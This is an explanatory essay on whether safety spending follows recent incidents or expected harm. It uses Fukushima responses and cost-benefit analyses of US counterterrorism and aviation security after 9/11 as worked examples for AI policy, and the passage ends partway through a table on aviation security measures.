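# Incident-driven priority setting in AI safety and the risk of fighting the last failure

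## What does it mean to fight the last failure?

After a disaster, governments and companies spend money and write rules to prevent a repeat. They fight the last failure when they take this too far and neglect other events likely to do more harm. The phrase adapts an old complaint about generals who prepare for the last war. Economists and risk analysts have studied the habit in American security spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same question of how much lawmaking, research funding and companies' safety staff time should go to harms that have already made the news, and how much to harms that nobody has yet seen.

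### Two responses to Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant's diesel generators started as designed, but about 40 minutes later a tsunami flooded all but one of them. The remaining cooling systems at three reactors failed over the following hours, and the cores partly melted.

Chubu Electric Power, another Japanese utility, runs the Hamaoka plant on the coast southwest of Tokyo. Eight months after the disaster, it began building a 1.6-kilometre sea wall there, which it had finished by 2016 (The Japan Times, 2016). The company said the wall and its other new measures should protect the plant from a tsunami as strong as Fukushima's (*Japan's Hamaoka atomic plant to build huge seawall*, 2011). It first planned a height of 18 metres. Then a government-sponsored panel predicted a tsunami of up to 19 metres, and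 Chubu's own studies predicted that the water would rise to 21.4 metres at the wall and breach a kilometre of it. The company added four metres, and *Chubu Electric adding 4 meters to breakwater at Hamaoka nuclear plant* put the new cost of all the tsunami measures at almost 150 billion yen, or $1.78 billion.

American regulators responded to Fukushima by planning for the loss of power rather than for another tsunami. In March 2012 they ordered every nuclear plant in the country to be able to cope indefinitely without its permanently installed alternating-current power, a requirement that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) later turned into a general rule. Plants met the order with portable pumps, generators and battery packs that plug into standard connection points, and depots in Phoenix and Memphis can deliver more within 24 hours. NEI's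 *Upgrades to Backup Safety Systems Part of Fukushima Response*, a fact sheet from the industry's trade body, traces the approach to the 2001 terrorist attacks, after which the companies had to plan for the impact of a large aircraft. They could not predict which equipment a crash would destroy, so they asked what they would need to cool the reactor if none of the installed systems worked, and the answer is the same whatever disables those systems. The Commission counted the requirement as a partial reply to a petition about solar storms, which can bring down a power grid for a long time.

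The sea wall is a *narrow fix*, a measure that blocks a repeat of one particular failure but does little against other failures of its kind. That does not make it a mistake, because seismologists expect a very large earthquake at Hamaoka and a tsunami is a real danger there. But the plant had other weaknesses. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reported that Chubu gave up its attempt to restart two of the reactors in September 2026, after an independent committee found that staff had been manipulating earthquake data since about 2012. The company had told the regulator that it generated 20 sets of seismic waves and picked the one nearest the average, but employees had chosen the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others to make it look average. The committee found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments, according to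 Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). A sea wall offers no protection against ground that shakes harder than the company had admitted. Portable generators would not have prevented the fraud either, but they would help if the shaking knocked out the plant's power.

### Expected harm and the next dollar

Comparing responses requires a measure of what each is worth. The usual measure is *expected harm*, which is the probability of each possible loss multiplied by its size, added up over all possible losses. For example, suppose a town faces three hazards and has $100,000 to spend (the figures are invented).

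| Hazard | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected harm per year | Share that $100,000 would remove | Harm removed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | 10% | $100 million | $10 million | 1% | $100,000 |
| Dam failure | 1% | $400 million | $4 million | 2% | $80,000 |
| Warehouse fire | 50% | $2 million | $1 million | 30% | $300,000 |

The town's expected harm is $15 million a year, of which the flood accounts for two thirds and the warehouse for a fifteenth. The money should still go to sprinklers for the warehouse, because the town built its levees long ago and another $100,000 would add little to them.

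The last column follows a formula that the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied to counterterrorism in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011). The benefit of a measure is the probability of a successful attack, times the loss the attack would cause, times the *risk reduction*, meaning the share of expected harm that the measure removes beyond what existing measures do. Mueller and Stewart ask whether the gain in safety is worth the money. They call "are we safer?" the wrong question, since even one guard at the door of one building makes a country safer by some microscopic amount. They add that large risks can be poor places for new spending, because people tend to take the cheap and effective steps first, such as putting up warning signs at a dangerous bend before rebuilding the road.

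The economist James Hammitt reaches the same conclusion in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, using three hypothetical risks. In his example, extra money removes more risk when spent on a smaller risk than on the largest one, so an agency that wants to remove as much risk as it can should rank the available actions rather than the risks. He also objects that the order of the risks depends on how one groups them. Air pollution may rank near the top as a single item, while some individual pollutants would rank near the bottom.

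Ranking actions takes far more information than ranking risks, because somebody has to know what each measure costs and how well it works. Hammitt accepts a ranking of risks as a substitute when the biggest risks are also the ones that money reduces fastest. Willis, Morral and colleagues (2005) similarly argue in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* that until the US government knows how effective its measures are, allocating security grants to cities by risk is the next best approach, because cities at higher risk probably have more and larger opportunities to reduce it. Even a good ranking of actions can mislead. Cox (2009) points out in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* that working down a priority list can fail to give the best result when the effects of the measures are uncertain and correlated. Two measures near the top may fail under the same conditions, so a cautious buyer might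 do better to pair one of them with a lower-ranked measure that works under different conditions.

*Risk-based allocation* divides money, rules or staff according to how much expected harm each additional unit of effort prevents, while *incident-led allocation* divides them according to which failures have recently drawn attention. Hammitt describes a case closer to the second. Staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the agency's work with their own view of the risks and found that its resources followed public perceptions, as measured by opinion polls. Indoor radon and climate change ranked lower in both public concern and agency priority than the staff's analysis suggested they should.

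### What an incident can do

Now suppose a dam fails in the next valley. The town's engineers find that it had the same design as their own, and they raise their estimate of the yearly chance of failure from 1% to 5%. Expected harm from the town's dam rises from $4 million to $20 million a year, and a measure that removes 2% of it is now worth $400,000 a year, more than the sprinklers. The town is right to move its money, because the incident is evidence that the risk is larger than people believed. The psychologist Paul Slovic says such an accident has signal value, meaning that people see it as new information about the likelihood of similar or worse accidents. His examples include the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters. But people can see more information in an event than it holds. In *Tactics, Targets, and Objectives*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that "a single instance"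 of an attack is not a pattern.

An incident can also draw attention without supplying evidence. If the neighbouring dam had a different design and failed through a defect that the town's dam does not share, the chance of failure at home is still 1%, but residents who watched the flood on television may still want their dam strengthened. A *salient incident* is vivid, recent and widely reported, whether or not it reveals anything about future harm. Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a sudden, harmful event that moves a problem up the political agenda, and Birkland (2009) notes that mass-casualty disasters create pressure to "do something". Attention to one problem leaves less for others. Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* summarises his work on Hurricane Katrina, in which he concludes that the turn to homeland security after 2001 reduced attention to natural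 hazards and helped to erode the disaster management needed when the storm struck in 2005.

Finally, an incident can lead to a narrow fix even when the town has read the evidence correctly. Suppose the neighbouring dam failed because a spillway gate jammed, and the council spends its $100,000 on new gate motors. Dams can also fail in other ways. If the motors remove 0.5% of the expected harm, while sirens and monitoring would have removed 2%, the town gets $100,000 a year of benefit instead of $400,000, and would have done better to buy the sprinklers.

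Airport security is the best-known example. Authorities banned small blades after the 2001 hijackers used them, and made passengers take off their shoes after a man hid a bomb in his. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, Schneier (2005) objects that such defences work only if they anticipate the next plot correctly, and that billions spent defending subways are wasted if the bomb goes off on a bus. He would rather fund investigation and emergency response, which help against any plot. In *Movie-Plot Threats in the Guardian*, he writes that British police caught the 2006 liquid-explosives plotters through intelligence work, which would have succeeded whatever the target or tactic. The argument is stronger for terrorism than for dams, because an attacker can respond to a defence by choosing another target and a flood cannot.

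Only the last two of these effects are errors. A risk-based budget should respond to evidence. Attention without evidence is a bad reason to spend, but it can still improve the budget if people had neglected the risk. Birkland accepts that this could be argued about terrorism before September 2001. So showing that spending followed an incident doesn't show that the spending was an error.

### Four tests

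An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or plainly could have. Legislators and managers rarely write down all their reasons, so it is hard to observe directly whether AI laws, safety funding and companies' safety work follow incidents or expected harm. Four questions help distinguish the two.

1. **How quickly did the response follow the incident?** A short gap is a hint of influence and no more. Birkland has revised his own earlier theory on this point, and now stresses that a focusing event may produce no change in policy at all.
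2. **Does its scope match only that incident?** The wall at Hamaoka answers to one kind of event, and the American order on backup power to many.
3. **Was it already planned?** A scandal may hurry a bill through its last vote without having had any part in what the bill contains.
4. **Does it fit the best estimates of expected harm?** This matters most, and it is usually the hardest to answer.

The answers can differ for a single response. The American nuclear order came a year and a day after the disaster, which looks incident-led, but its scope was wide and it built on equipment that plants had bought for another reason. A broad and sensible design doesn't show that a response was the best use of the money, though, and there is much less evidence on expected harm. The Commission justified the order as necessary for adequate protection of the public, a ground that exempts a requirement from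 its usual comparison of costs and benefits. It published such a comparison when it made the requirement permanent in 2019, but most plants had complied by then, and the analysis counted only about $7.2 million in extra costs. NEI puts the industry's total spending on post-Fukushima measures at more than $4 billion.

### Two opposite charges about AI

In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that AI policy focuses on visible, present harms and neglects unprecedented ones. A black swan, a term popularized by the writer Nassim Taleb, is an extreme event that is hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. Kolt says American and European proposals dealt mainly with immediate risks to individuals, such as biased decisions and breaches of privacy, and left gaps around general-purpose systems, deliberate misuse, and slow damage to political institutions. He traces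 the European gaps to a legal tradition of product safety, which looks at how a product affects its user. Part of his criticism is out of date, because he was judging drafts of the European Union's AI Act, and the final text includes duties for general-purpose models.

The opposite criticism is that AI safety focuses on imagined future disasters that resemble movie plots, such as a machine escaping human control, while ordinary AI systems injure people today.

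The critique of security spending after 2001 can support either side. Someone who agrees with Kolt can say that a law written around the latest chatbot scandal repeats the mistake of the shoe rule. Someone who doubts the catastrophes can cite Mueller and Stewart on *probability neglect*, the habit of reacting to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how likely it is. They found that the US Department of Homeland Security studied the consequences of attacks at length but said almost nothing about their likelihood. Schneier's objection also supports both sides, since his movie plots include both an untried attack, anthrax from crop dusters, and one that had been attempted, the shoe bomb.

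The two sides disagree most about what to do when nobody knows the probability of a disaster. Kolt wants cost-benefit analysis of AI rules to give more weight to worst-case outcomes. He draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks that choosing the policy with the least bad worst case is generally a poor guide but a useful one when no probabilities are available. Mueller and Stewart also draw on Sunstein, for the idea of probability neglect, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They want officials to weigh the whole range of threats, and they deny that this method fails when a tiny probability is combined with an enormous loss. They had, however, decades of records of terrorist attacks and insurers' prices to work from. Nothing comparable exists for an unprecedented AI catastrophe, and estimates of expected harm depend heavily on the missing probability. Mueller and Stewart allow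 that a nuclear explosion in a crowded city might cost $5 trillion. For an AI disaster of that size, a chance of one in a thousand each year would mean expected harm of $5 billion a year, and one in a million would mean $5 million.

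## Was the rise in American security spending after 9/11 worth its cost?

Nobody knows how often terrorists would have struck the United States if the country had not tightened its security after 11 September 2001. Mueller and Stewart therefore used *break-even analysis*. They calculated how many attacks the country would have had to face for the spending to be worth its cost, and then considered whether that many were likely.

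### The formula and the Boston case

Suppose terrorists would carry out N successful attacks a year if nobody tried to stop them, and each attack would cause a loss of L. A measure with risk reduction r then prevents harm worth N × r × L a year. It pays for itself when that amount reaches its annual cost, C, which gives

N = C / (r × L)

*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) applied the formula to the growth in domestic counterterrorism budgets. The United States spent about $25 billion a year before the attacks, in 2010 dollars. Over the next decade it spent about $75 billion a year more than that, with $50 billion of the increase going through federal departments, an estimated $15 billion to intelligence on domestic threats, and $10 billion through state and local governments.

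They made an assumption about risk reduction that favours the spending: the measures already in place in 2001, together with a more watchful public, removed 45% of the risk, and the new money removed another 50%, leaving 5%. There is reason to think the new money did less than this, because later purchases tend to be worse value. They cite a study of shopping centres in which getting people to report suspicious packages cut the risk by 60%, while searching bags at the entrances, which is costly and inconvenient, cut it by 15%. Passengers also foiled the shoe bomber in 2001 and the underwear bomber in 2009.

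The remaining input is the loss from each attack, and Mueller and Stewart had already reviewed estimates of it in *Terror, security, and money* (2011). The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 killed three people and injured hundreds, and the city lost business during a manhunt of nearly four days. Mueller and Stewart put the total loss at about $500 million. With C at $75 billion, r at 0.5 and the loss at $0.5 billion, N is 75 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 300. For the new spending to break even, the country would have had to suffer 300 attacks like Boston every year without any security measures, and the spending would have had to stop 150 of them.

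The same calculation for other sizes of attack gives the following.

| Attack | Loss | Attacks needed without any measures | Attacks the new spending must stop | Attacks that would still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year | 750 a year | 75 a year |
| Boston bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 150 a year | 15 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 15 a year | 3 every 2 years |
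| 9/11 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 3 years | 1 every 27 years |
| Nuclear bomb in a port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years | 1 every 13 years | 1 every 133 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 67 years | 1 every 667 years |

The last column, which is not in their article, follows from their assumption that all the measures together remove 95% of the risk, if that means fewer attacks rather than milder ones. If the spending had broken even by stopping attacks like Boston, about 15 a year would still have got through. But in the twelve years after 2001, Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States, 16 of them with guns. So the spending cannot have paid for itself by stopping small attacks or attacks like London's.

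The check does not work for the largest attacks. If one attack on the scale of 9/11 got through every 27 years, the chance of seeing none in twelve years would be about 64%. We would therefore expect to see no such attack in the years after 2001 whether the spending was worthwhile or whether it was useless and such attacks were very rare anyway.

Less expensive programmes need to prevent fewer attacks to justify their cost. The FBI spends close to $3 billion a year on counterterrorism, a twenty-fifth of $75 billion. If its work removes 90% of the risk, the budget would be justified as long as an attack like 9/11 would otherwise happen once every 60 years. If the attacks were like the Boston Marathon bombing, the FBI would have to stop six a year. Mueller and Stewart accept that some people will find the 60-year figure plausible and that others will regard 9/11 as a freak event. They call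 the 90% generous, and it is hard to believe if other agencies and a vigilant public also remove much of the risk. At 50%, the budget would be justified only if an attack like 9/11 would otherwise happen at least once every 33 years.

### Why the 2011 figures look worse

In an earlier article, from 2011, Mueller and Stewart calculated that the same $75 billion a year in new spending would break even only if there were 1,667 attacks a year, more than four a day. This number was higher mainly because they assumed losses of $100 million per attack, which was then their figure for something like the car bomb that failed to go off in Times Square in 2010. By 2014 they thought that bomb might have caused losses about as large as those in Boston. In 2011 they had also split the risk reduction into 50% for the old measures and vigilance and 45% for the new spending, and they reversed those figures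 in 2014. With the 2014 split, the break-even number for $100 million attacks falls from 1,667 to 1,500 a year, and larger attacks lower it further.

The 2011 wording also overstates the requirement. The article says the measures would have to deter or foil all 1,667 attacks, but that is the number that would happen with no security at all. Mueller and Stewart (2014) correctly say in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* that the new measures would have to stop 45% of them, which is still a large number, about two a day.

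The $75 billion leaves out much of the cost. Mueller and Stewart put the added cost of domestic security over the whole decade at more than $1 trillion. About $690 billion of this was direct spending: $360 billion by federal agencies on homeland security, and $110 billion each on intelligence, by state and local governments, and by private companies. The other $417 billion was opportunity cost, or what people gave up because of the measures. The largest part was $245 billion in lost output and consumer welfare. Airport delays took up $100 billion worth of passengers' time, and premiums for terrorism insurance came to $40 billion. The remaining $32 billion was the value placed on the lives of people who died in crashes after choosing to drive short distances to avoid the airport.

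None of this includes the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Stimson Center's *First Full Accounting of US Counterterrorism Finds US has Spent $2.8 Trillion* (2018) includes military spending abroad and puts the total at $2.8 trillion from 2002 to 2017, with annual spending peaking at $260 billion in 2008. Such totals will be harder to produce in future. The count drew on the White House budget office's reports on homeland security spending, according to the Stimson Center's *Stimson Study Group on Counterterrorism Spending*, and the office stopped issuing them under Donald Trump, according to The Independent's *US spent $2.8tn on counterterrorism*.

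The answer also depends on when one does the calculation. In the months after the attacks, intelligence officials estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the country. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, recalled that security experts had expected "dozens and dozens and multi-years of attacks like this". Anyone who believed that would have expected more than three attacks like 9/11 every four years, and $75 billion a year would have looked cheap. But by 2005, as Mueller and Stewart note, the FBI and other agencies had failed to find a single true al-Qaeda sleeper cell in the United States. Spending kept rising. The hasty spending of 2001 is easier to defend than the budgets of 2010, which officials wrote when they had much better evidence.

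### How heavy-tailed losses move the result

Most terrorist attacks kill nobody, and a few kill so many people that they account for much of the death toll. Statisticians call such losses *heavy-tailed*. Expected harm is hard to estimate from experience because a long run of ordinary years provides little information about the deadliest attacks.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) examined whether an attack as deadly as 9/11 was surprising, given all the smaller ones. They took 13,274 deadly attacks around the world between 1968 and 2007 and removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people, so it would not influence the answer. They fitted a curve to the attacks that killed about ten or more people, and calculated the chance that at least one attack in the period would cause 2,749 deaths or more. They repeated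 this on 10,000 random resamplings of the data to see how much the answer depended on which attacks happened to be in the record.

The best-known of their curves is the power law. In their fit, the number of attacks that kill at least x people is proportional to x to the power −1.4, so attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. On this curve, one severe attack in 2,600 is as deadly as 9/11, but such attacks account for about a tenth of expected deaths from severe attacks. Two other curves, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, fitted the data about as well but give lower probabilities to the deadliest attacks. The estimated chance of at least one attack like 9/11 over the forty years was 11% with the log-normal, 19% with the stretched exponential, and 30% or 35% with the power law, depending on whether they fixed the starting point of the tail or re-estimated it each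 time. The 90% confidence interval for the 35% estimate is 18% to 67%.

They conclude that the size of 9/11 was not a statistical outlier. Mueller and Stewart call the attack an aberration, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to. An event with a one-in-three chance of happening somewhere in the world in forty years is not a fluke, but no single country should expect one every other year. Spread evenly over time, a probability of 11% to 35% in forty years means about one attack every 90 to 340 years worldwide. The break-even figure for $75 billion is three attacks every four years in the United States alone.

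The comparison needs a correction because the historical record comes from a world that already had some security, while the break-even figure is for a world with none. If the older measures account for all of the 45% that Mueller and Stewart attribute to those measures and public vigilance together, the break-even rate falls to about two attacks every five years. That is still nearly 40 times the highest worldwide estimate.

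Heavy tails narrow this gap, because the next attack to exceed 9/11 might exceed it by a lot. For a power law with exponent α (here 2.4, one more than the 1.4 above), the average size of events above any threshold in the tail is the threshold multiplied by (α − 1) / (α − 2). With α at 2.4, attacks at least as deadly as 9/11 are on average 3.5 times as deadly as 9/11. If the costs grow in proportion to deaths, the gap shrinks from nearly 40 times to about 11. About 15% of the resamplings gave a heavier tail, with an average α of 2.21, which raises the multiplier to nearly 6. For international attacks alone, Clauset and Woodard estimated α at 1.93. Below 2, the formula no longer applies and the average is infinite. Real death tolls are finite, so the curve has to stop somewhere, but the record of past attacks does not show where. Anyone who uses the curve to calculate expected harm has to get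 an upper limit on deaths from another source.

The estimates are just as sensitive to other choices. For rich countries, the chance over the forty years was about 3% when software set the start of the tail and 22.5% when the researchers fixed it at ten deaths. A second database, with a broader definition of terrorism, gave 53% for the whole world. All these figures assume that the process behind terrorism stays roughly the same over decades. They also measure the size of an attack in deaths, whereas the break-even formula uses monetary losses.

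Mueller and Stewart, in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, reply that many hazards vary widely from year to year and that analysts can still assess them. They point out that tornado deaths can vary twentyfold. The comparison is weak because terrorism deaths vary far more. By their own table, terrorists killed 2,982 people in the United States in 2001 and about eight a year from 2002 to 2016, a difference of more than 350 times.

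Their argument is stronger on nuclear terrorism, where others did supply the largest possible disaster. The new spending would break even if, without any security, terrorists had a 3% chance each year of exploding a nuclear bomb at Grand Central, and the spending halved that chance. Some experts thought the danger was greater. The political scientist Graham Allison judged in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorists or otherwise, at 20% a year. Mueller and Stewart observe that both deadlines have passed. This is strong evidence against Garwin's estimate, which implied only a 9% chance of eleven years without an explosion. It is much weaker evidence against Allison's, since an event with slightly better than even odds often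 fails to happen. Nor can we infer from it whether the true chance is one in a hundred a year or one in a million.

### Attackers who adapt

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the usual way of calculating terrorism risk fails because terrorists can adapt. The method, which engineers developed for nuclear reactors, multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage it would do. But an attacker may know things the defender does not, and may learn more before deciding what to do.

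In one of their examples, terrorists can attack either of two ports. An attack on port A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on port B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting the deaths at either to 200,000. The usual analysis puts all the money into port B because it looks like the obvious target. But if the terrorists can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work, 40% of the time they will learn that it wouldn't and attack A instead. Guarding only B then saves 540,000 lives on average, and guarding both saves 576,000.

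Records of past attacks can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who sees that 46% of type A attacks have succeeded and only 11% of type B, and so strengthens the defences against type A. Unknown to the defender, there are two kinds of attacker. Elite attackers succeed half the time with type A and ten times out of eleven with type B, while ordinary attackers succeed 5% of the time with type A and 10% with type B. Type B works better for both groups, but has a poor record because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. When the new defences push everyone towards type B, the success rate of each group roughly doubles. Brown and Cox argue that having analysts allow for what terrorists know when they set their probabilities may be worse than useless if the attacker knows something the analysts don't. They would rather have officials choose defences that hold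 up under many possible probabilities, and build power grids and other systems that recover quickly whatever the cause of the damage.

Break-even analysis avoids part of this objection because it does not require the probability of an attack. It still requires an estimate of how much the spending reduces risk, which depends on how attackers respond. If guards at one port send terrorists to another, the fall in attacks at the guarded port greatly overstates what the guards achieved. Such adaptation weakens the case for the spending, but deterrence strengthens it, because people who see the defences and give up do not appear in the statistics. The small number of attacks since 2001 might therefore be the spending's main achievement.

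Mueller and Stewart accept that security has moved some attacks. For example, would-be terrorists who wanted to hit the American military have mostly picked recruiting offices in towns over well-guarded bases. But they argue that anyone determined to kill people can find another target, so guards at particular places can't be what protects the country in general. They add that there were few plots in the months and years just after 9/11, before the new measures were working. They find it unlikely that clever terrorists are still biding their time after more than a decade. They also don't believe that officials have secretly foiled a large number of plots. The *Washington Post* reporter Dana Priest asked officials for even general descriptions of foiled plots that she could print, and they gave her none.

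These are good replies about shootings and home-made bombs, which need little preparation and can happen anywhere. They are less convincing about an attack like 9/11. Mueller and Stewart report that, according to its chief planner, the hardest part of the plot was getting the hijackers into the country. They cite this as evidence that the older controls already did some good, but it also suggests that large plots have bottlenecks that remain even if the attackers change targets. Analysts can at least count deterrence explicitly. CREATE's *benefit cost analysis for counter terrorism*, from a research centre at the University of Southern California, describes a method that values deterrence separately from making attacks less likely to succeed and making them less harmful. The centre's researchers tried the method on defences against shoulder-fired missiles aimed at airliners.

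### Fear and war as part of the damage

People dread terrorism more than car accidents, and a government might reasonably pay to relieve that dread. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing each life lost to terrorism at about twice the usual $7 million. Mueller and Stewart calculate that, at $14 million a life, the roughly $100 billion the country then spent each year on domestic counterterrorism would have to save between 6,000 and 7,000 people annually to justify its cost. The Los Angeles police cost $1.3 billion a year and would justify that by saving about 185 lives at the usual value, in a city with some 300 homicides and about as many traffic deaths a year.

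Their loss figures already include much of the cost of fear. The London bombings killed 52 people, whose lives they value at $400 million, and they put the total loss at $5 billion. Counting more of that cost would not justify the spending either, because the number of attacks needed to justify it falls only in proportion to the rise in the loss per attack. If an attack like Boston cost twice their estimate, it would still take 150 a year. For one such attack a year to justify the money, the loss would have to be $150 billion, 300 times their estimate.

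Mueller and Stewart also doubt that the fear does as much harm as people suppose. After a gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, the city's hotels were slightly fuller in the first quarter of the next year than a year earlier. The effects of 9/11 were larger. Air travel took more than three years to recover, and hundreds of people died because they drove instead of flying. But fear can justify the spending only if the spending reduces it, and after more than a trillion dollars, many Americans still told pollsters that they felt no safer from terrorism than before 9/11. This is a strong reply, though the polls cannot show how frightened people would have been if the government had done little.

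War is a more serious problem for their conclusion. The 2001 attacks helped cause the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes estimated the cost of the Iraq war alone at $3 trillion. If another 9/11 would lead to another such war, the loss from the attack is $3.2 trillion instead of $200 billion. The $75 billion a year would then break even at one attack every 21 years. That is about four times the rate implied by Clauset and Woodard's 35% estimate. It is also above the rate implied by the 67% at the top of their confidence interval, which is one attack every 36 years. With the earlier correction for security that already existed, the spending would break even at one attack every 39 years, which is just inside the interval.

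Mueller and Stewart answer that the spending did not take the place of war, since the United States both spent the money and went to war. One can also count the wars as a cost of counterterrorism instead of a cost of the attack, which makes counterterrorism look even more expensive. Above all, they say, the wars were a choice, and the United States could have avoided their cost by not overreacting. They recall that Ronald Reagan withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a suicide bomber killed 241 marines there in 1983, and won re-election the next year. Public support for invading Iraq rose after 9/11 but fell back to about its earlier level within months, well before the invasion.

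This is hard to fault as advice to a president. But the officials who run border controls do not decide whether the country goes to war, and if they think a large attack would make war more likely, they have reason to count some of the war's cost as part of the loss from an attack. How much they should count depends on the probability of war. If an attack had a 50% chance of leading to another war like Iraq, the expected loss would be $1.7 trillion, and the security spending would have to prevent one such attack about every 11 years to be worth its cost.

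### What the verdict depends on

Changing several of the inputs has little effect on the result. The older measures and the public's vigilance leave at most 55% of the risk for new spending to remove, so even perfect success would only lower the figure for attacks like Boston from 300 to 273. Some of the extra money paid for other things, such as patrolling the border. Even when Mueller and Stewart counted only half of the extra money, the measures would have had to stop an attack like the one in Times Square every day to justify the cost.

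The answer can change by a factor of ten or more depending on how often attacks at least as large as 9/11 would happen, how bad the worst would be, and whether a war would follow. It also depends on how much of the harm from such attacks the spending prevents. Mueller and Stewart's table assumes 50% in every column, which is generous for the largest attacks, because concrete posts that stop a car bomb do nothing against a nuclear one. They argue that anyone who finds a nuclear attack dangerously likely should pay for international agreements to keep track of nuclear material and for sting operations against people who trade in it. A frightening worst case may therefore justify spending money, but not necessarily on the measures in the budget. The government had no good figures of its own to set against theirs, since a National Research Council committee had found in 2010 that the Department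 of Homeland Security's methods for analysing terrorism risk were inadequate.

The formula is most useful for comparing programmes. If the FBI reduces risk by the more cautious 50%, and attacks in the 9/11 class cost 3.5 times as much as 9/11, as the power law suggests, its $3 billion a year breaks even at one such attack about every 117 years. That rate falls within the range of Clauset and Woodard's worldwide estimates, and the calculation leaves out the smaller plots the FBI stops. On the same assumptions, the whole $75 billion breaks even at one such attack about every five years.

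## Which security measures and places got the money?

Some programmes funded by the $75 billion a year of new spending were far better value than others. Stronger cockpit doors and armed air marshals were both meant to prevent another 9/11, but by one estimate the marshals cost 225 times as much as the doors per life saved. The government also had to decide how much to give each state and city without a reliable way to measure their risks.

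### Cockpit doors and air marshals

After the attacks, the US government made airlines fit cockpit doors that withstand blows and small-arms fire. It also enlarged the Federal Air Marshal Service, whose armed officers sit among the passengers, from 33 marshals to at least 2,500. Both are narrow fixes, since neither does much to stop a bomb.

Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, compared the two in 2008 with a simple formula:

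cost per life saved = annual cost / (risk reduction × deaths expected each year without the new security)

Stewart and Mueller assumed that without the new security the country would suffer one repeat of 9/11 every ten years, or about 300 deaths a year. They credited half of the risk reduction to everything that happens before boarding, from intelligence work to bag searches. They divided the other half equally between the cockpit door, passengers and crew who fight back, and air marshals, which gives each 16.67%. But marshals can only help on the flights they board, which according to press reports were fewer than 5% of the total. Stewart and Mueller used 10% because the service tries to pick the riskier flights. This cuts the marshal programme's share of the risk reduction to 1.67%.

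| Measure | Annual cost | Risk reduction | Lives saved per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit doors | $40 million | 16.67% | 50 | $800,000 |
| Air marshals | $900 million | 1.67% | 5 | $180 million |

American regulators typically accept a maximum cost of between $1 million and $10 million per life saved. The cost per life saved is well under that limit for cockpit doors but far above it for air marshals.

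The equal split is a guess, but the conclusion does not depend on it. With a life valued at $10 million, the doors are worth their cost if they remove at least 1.33% of the risk. The marshals would have to remove 30%, which they cannot do while they are on a tenth of flights.

The assumed frequency of attacks matters more. The assumed rate of one 9/11 a decade in the United States alone is far above Clauset and Woodard's worldwide estimates of one every 90 to 340 years. Counting only deaths, at $10 million a life, the doors break even at one attack every 125 years and the marshals at nearly two a year. Counting all the damage from 9/11, about $200 billion, the doors break even at one attack every 830 years or so and the marshals at one every four years.

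Passengers may have contributed more than either the cockpit doors or the air marshals, at no cost. Before 2001, airlines trained crews to cooperate with hijackers, who usually wanted to land and negotiate. The people on the fourth plane hijacked on September 11 had heard what happened to the other three, and they fought back. Hijackers since then have had to expect passengers to resist. Giving passengers more than a third of the credit for security in the air would leave less for the doors and marshals.

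A reinforced cockpit door can also protect a pilot who intends to crash the plane. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The estimate of 50 lives saved a year does not include such cases.

### Barriers, armed pilots and fewer marshals

The doors are also vulnerable because pilots have to open them during long flights for meals and toilet breaks. An aviation standards body found that a trained team could take the cockpit in seconds while a door is open. One remedy is a secondary barrier, a light gate that the crew pulls across the aisle before opening the door. *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) compared these barriers with the marshals and with a programme that lets volunteer pilots carry guns.

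This time they treated security as a series of layers, all of which a hijacker has to get past. They gave each of eleven checks before boarding a 10% chance of stopping the plot. Passengers got 5%, the crew 10%, any police officers who happened to be on board 1%, and the door 75%. The chance of getting past all of them is

0.9¹¹ × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.066

so about 93% of plots would fail even without the three extra measures. A barrier as good as the door would stop three quarters of the remaining 6.6%, which takes about 5 percentage points off the total risk. Marshals on a tenth of flights would take off 0.7 points, and armed pilots on a quarter of flights 1.7. The table uses Stewart and Mueller's rounded figures and their middle estimate of the loss from one hijacked plane, $50 billion.

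| Measure | Annual cost | Share of total risk removed | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5% | 1 every 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | 1 every 50 years |
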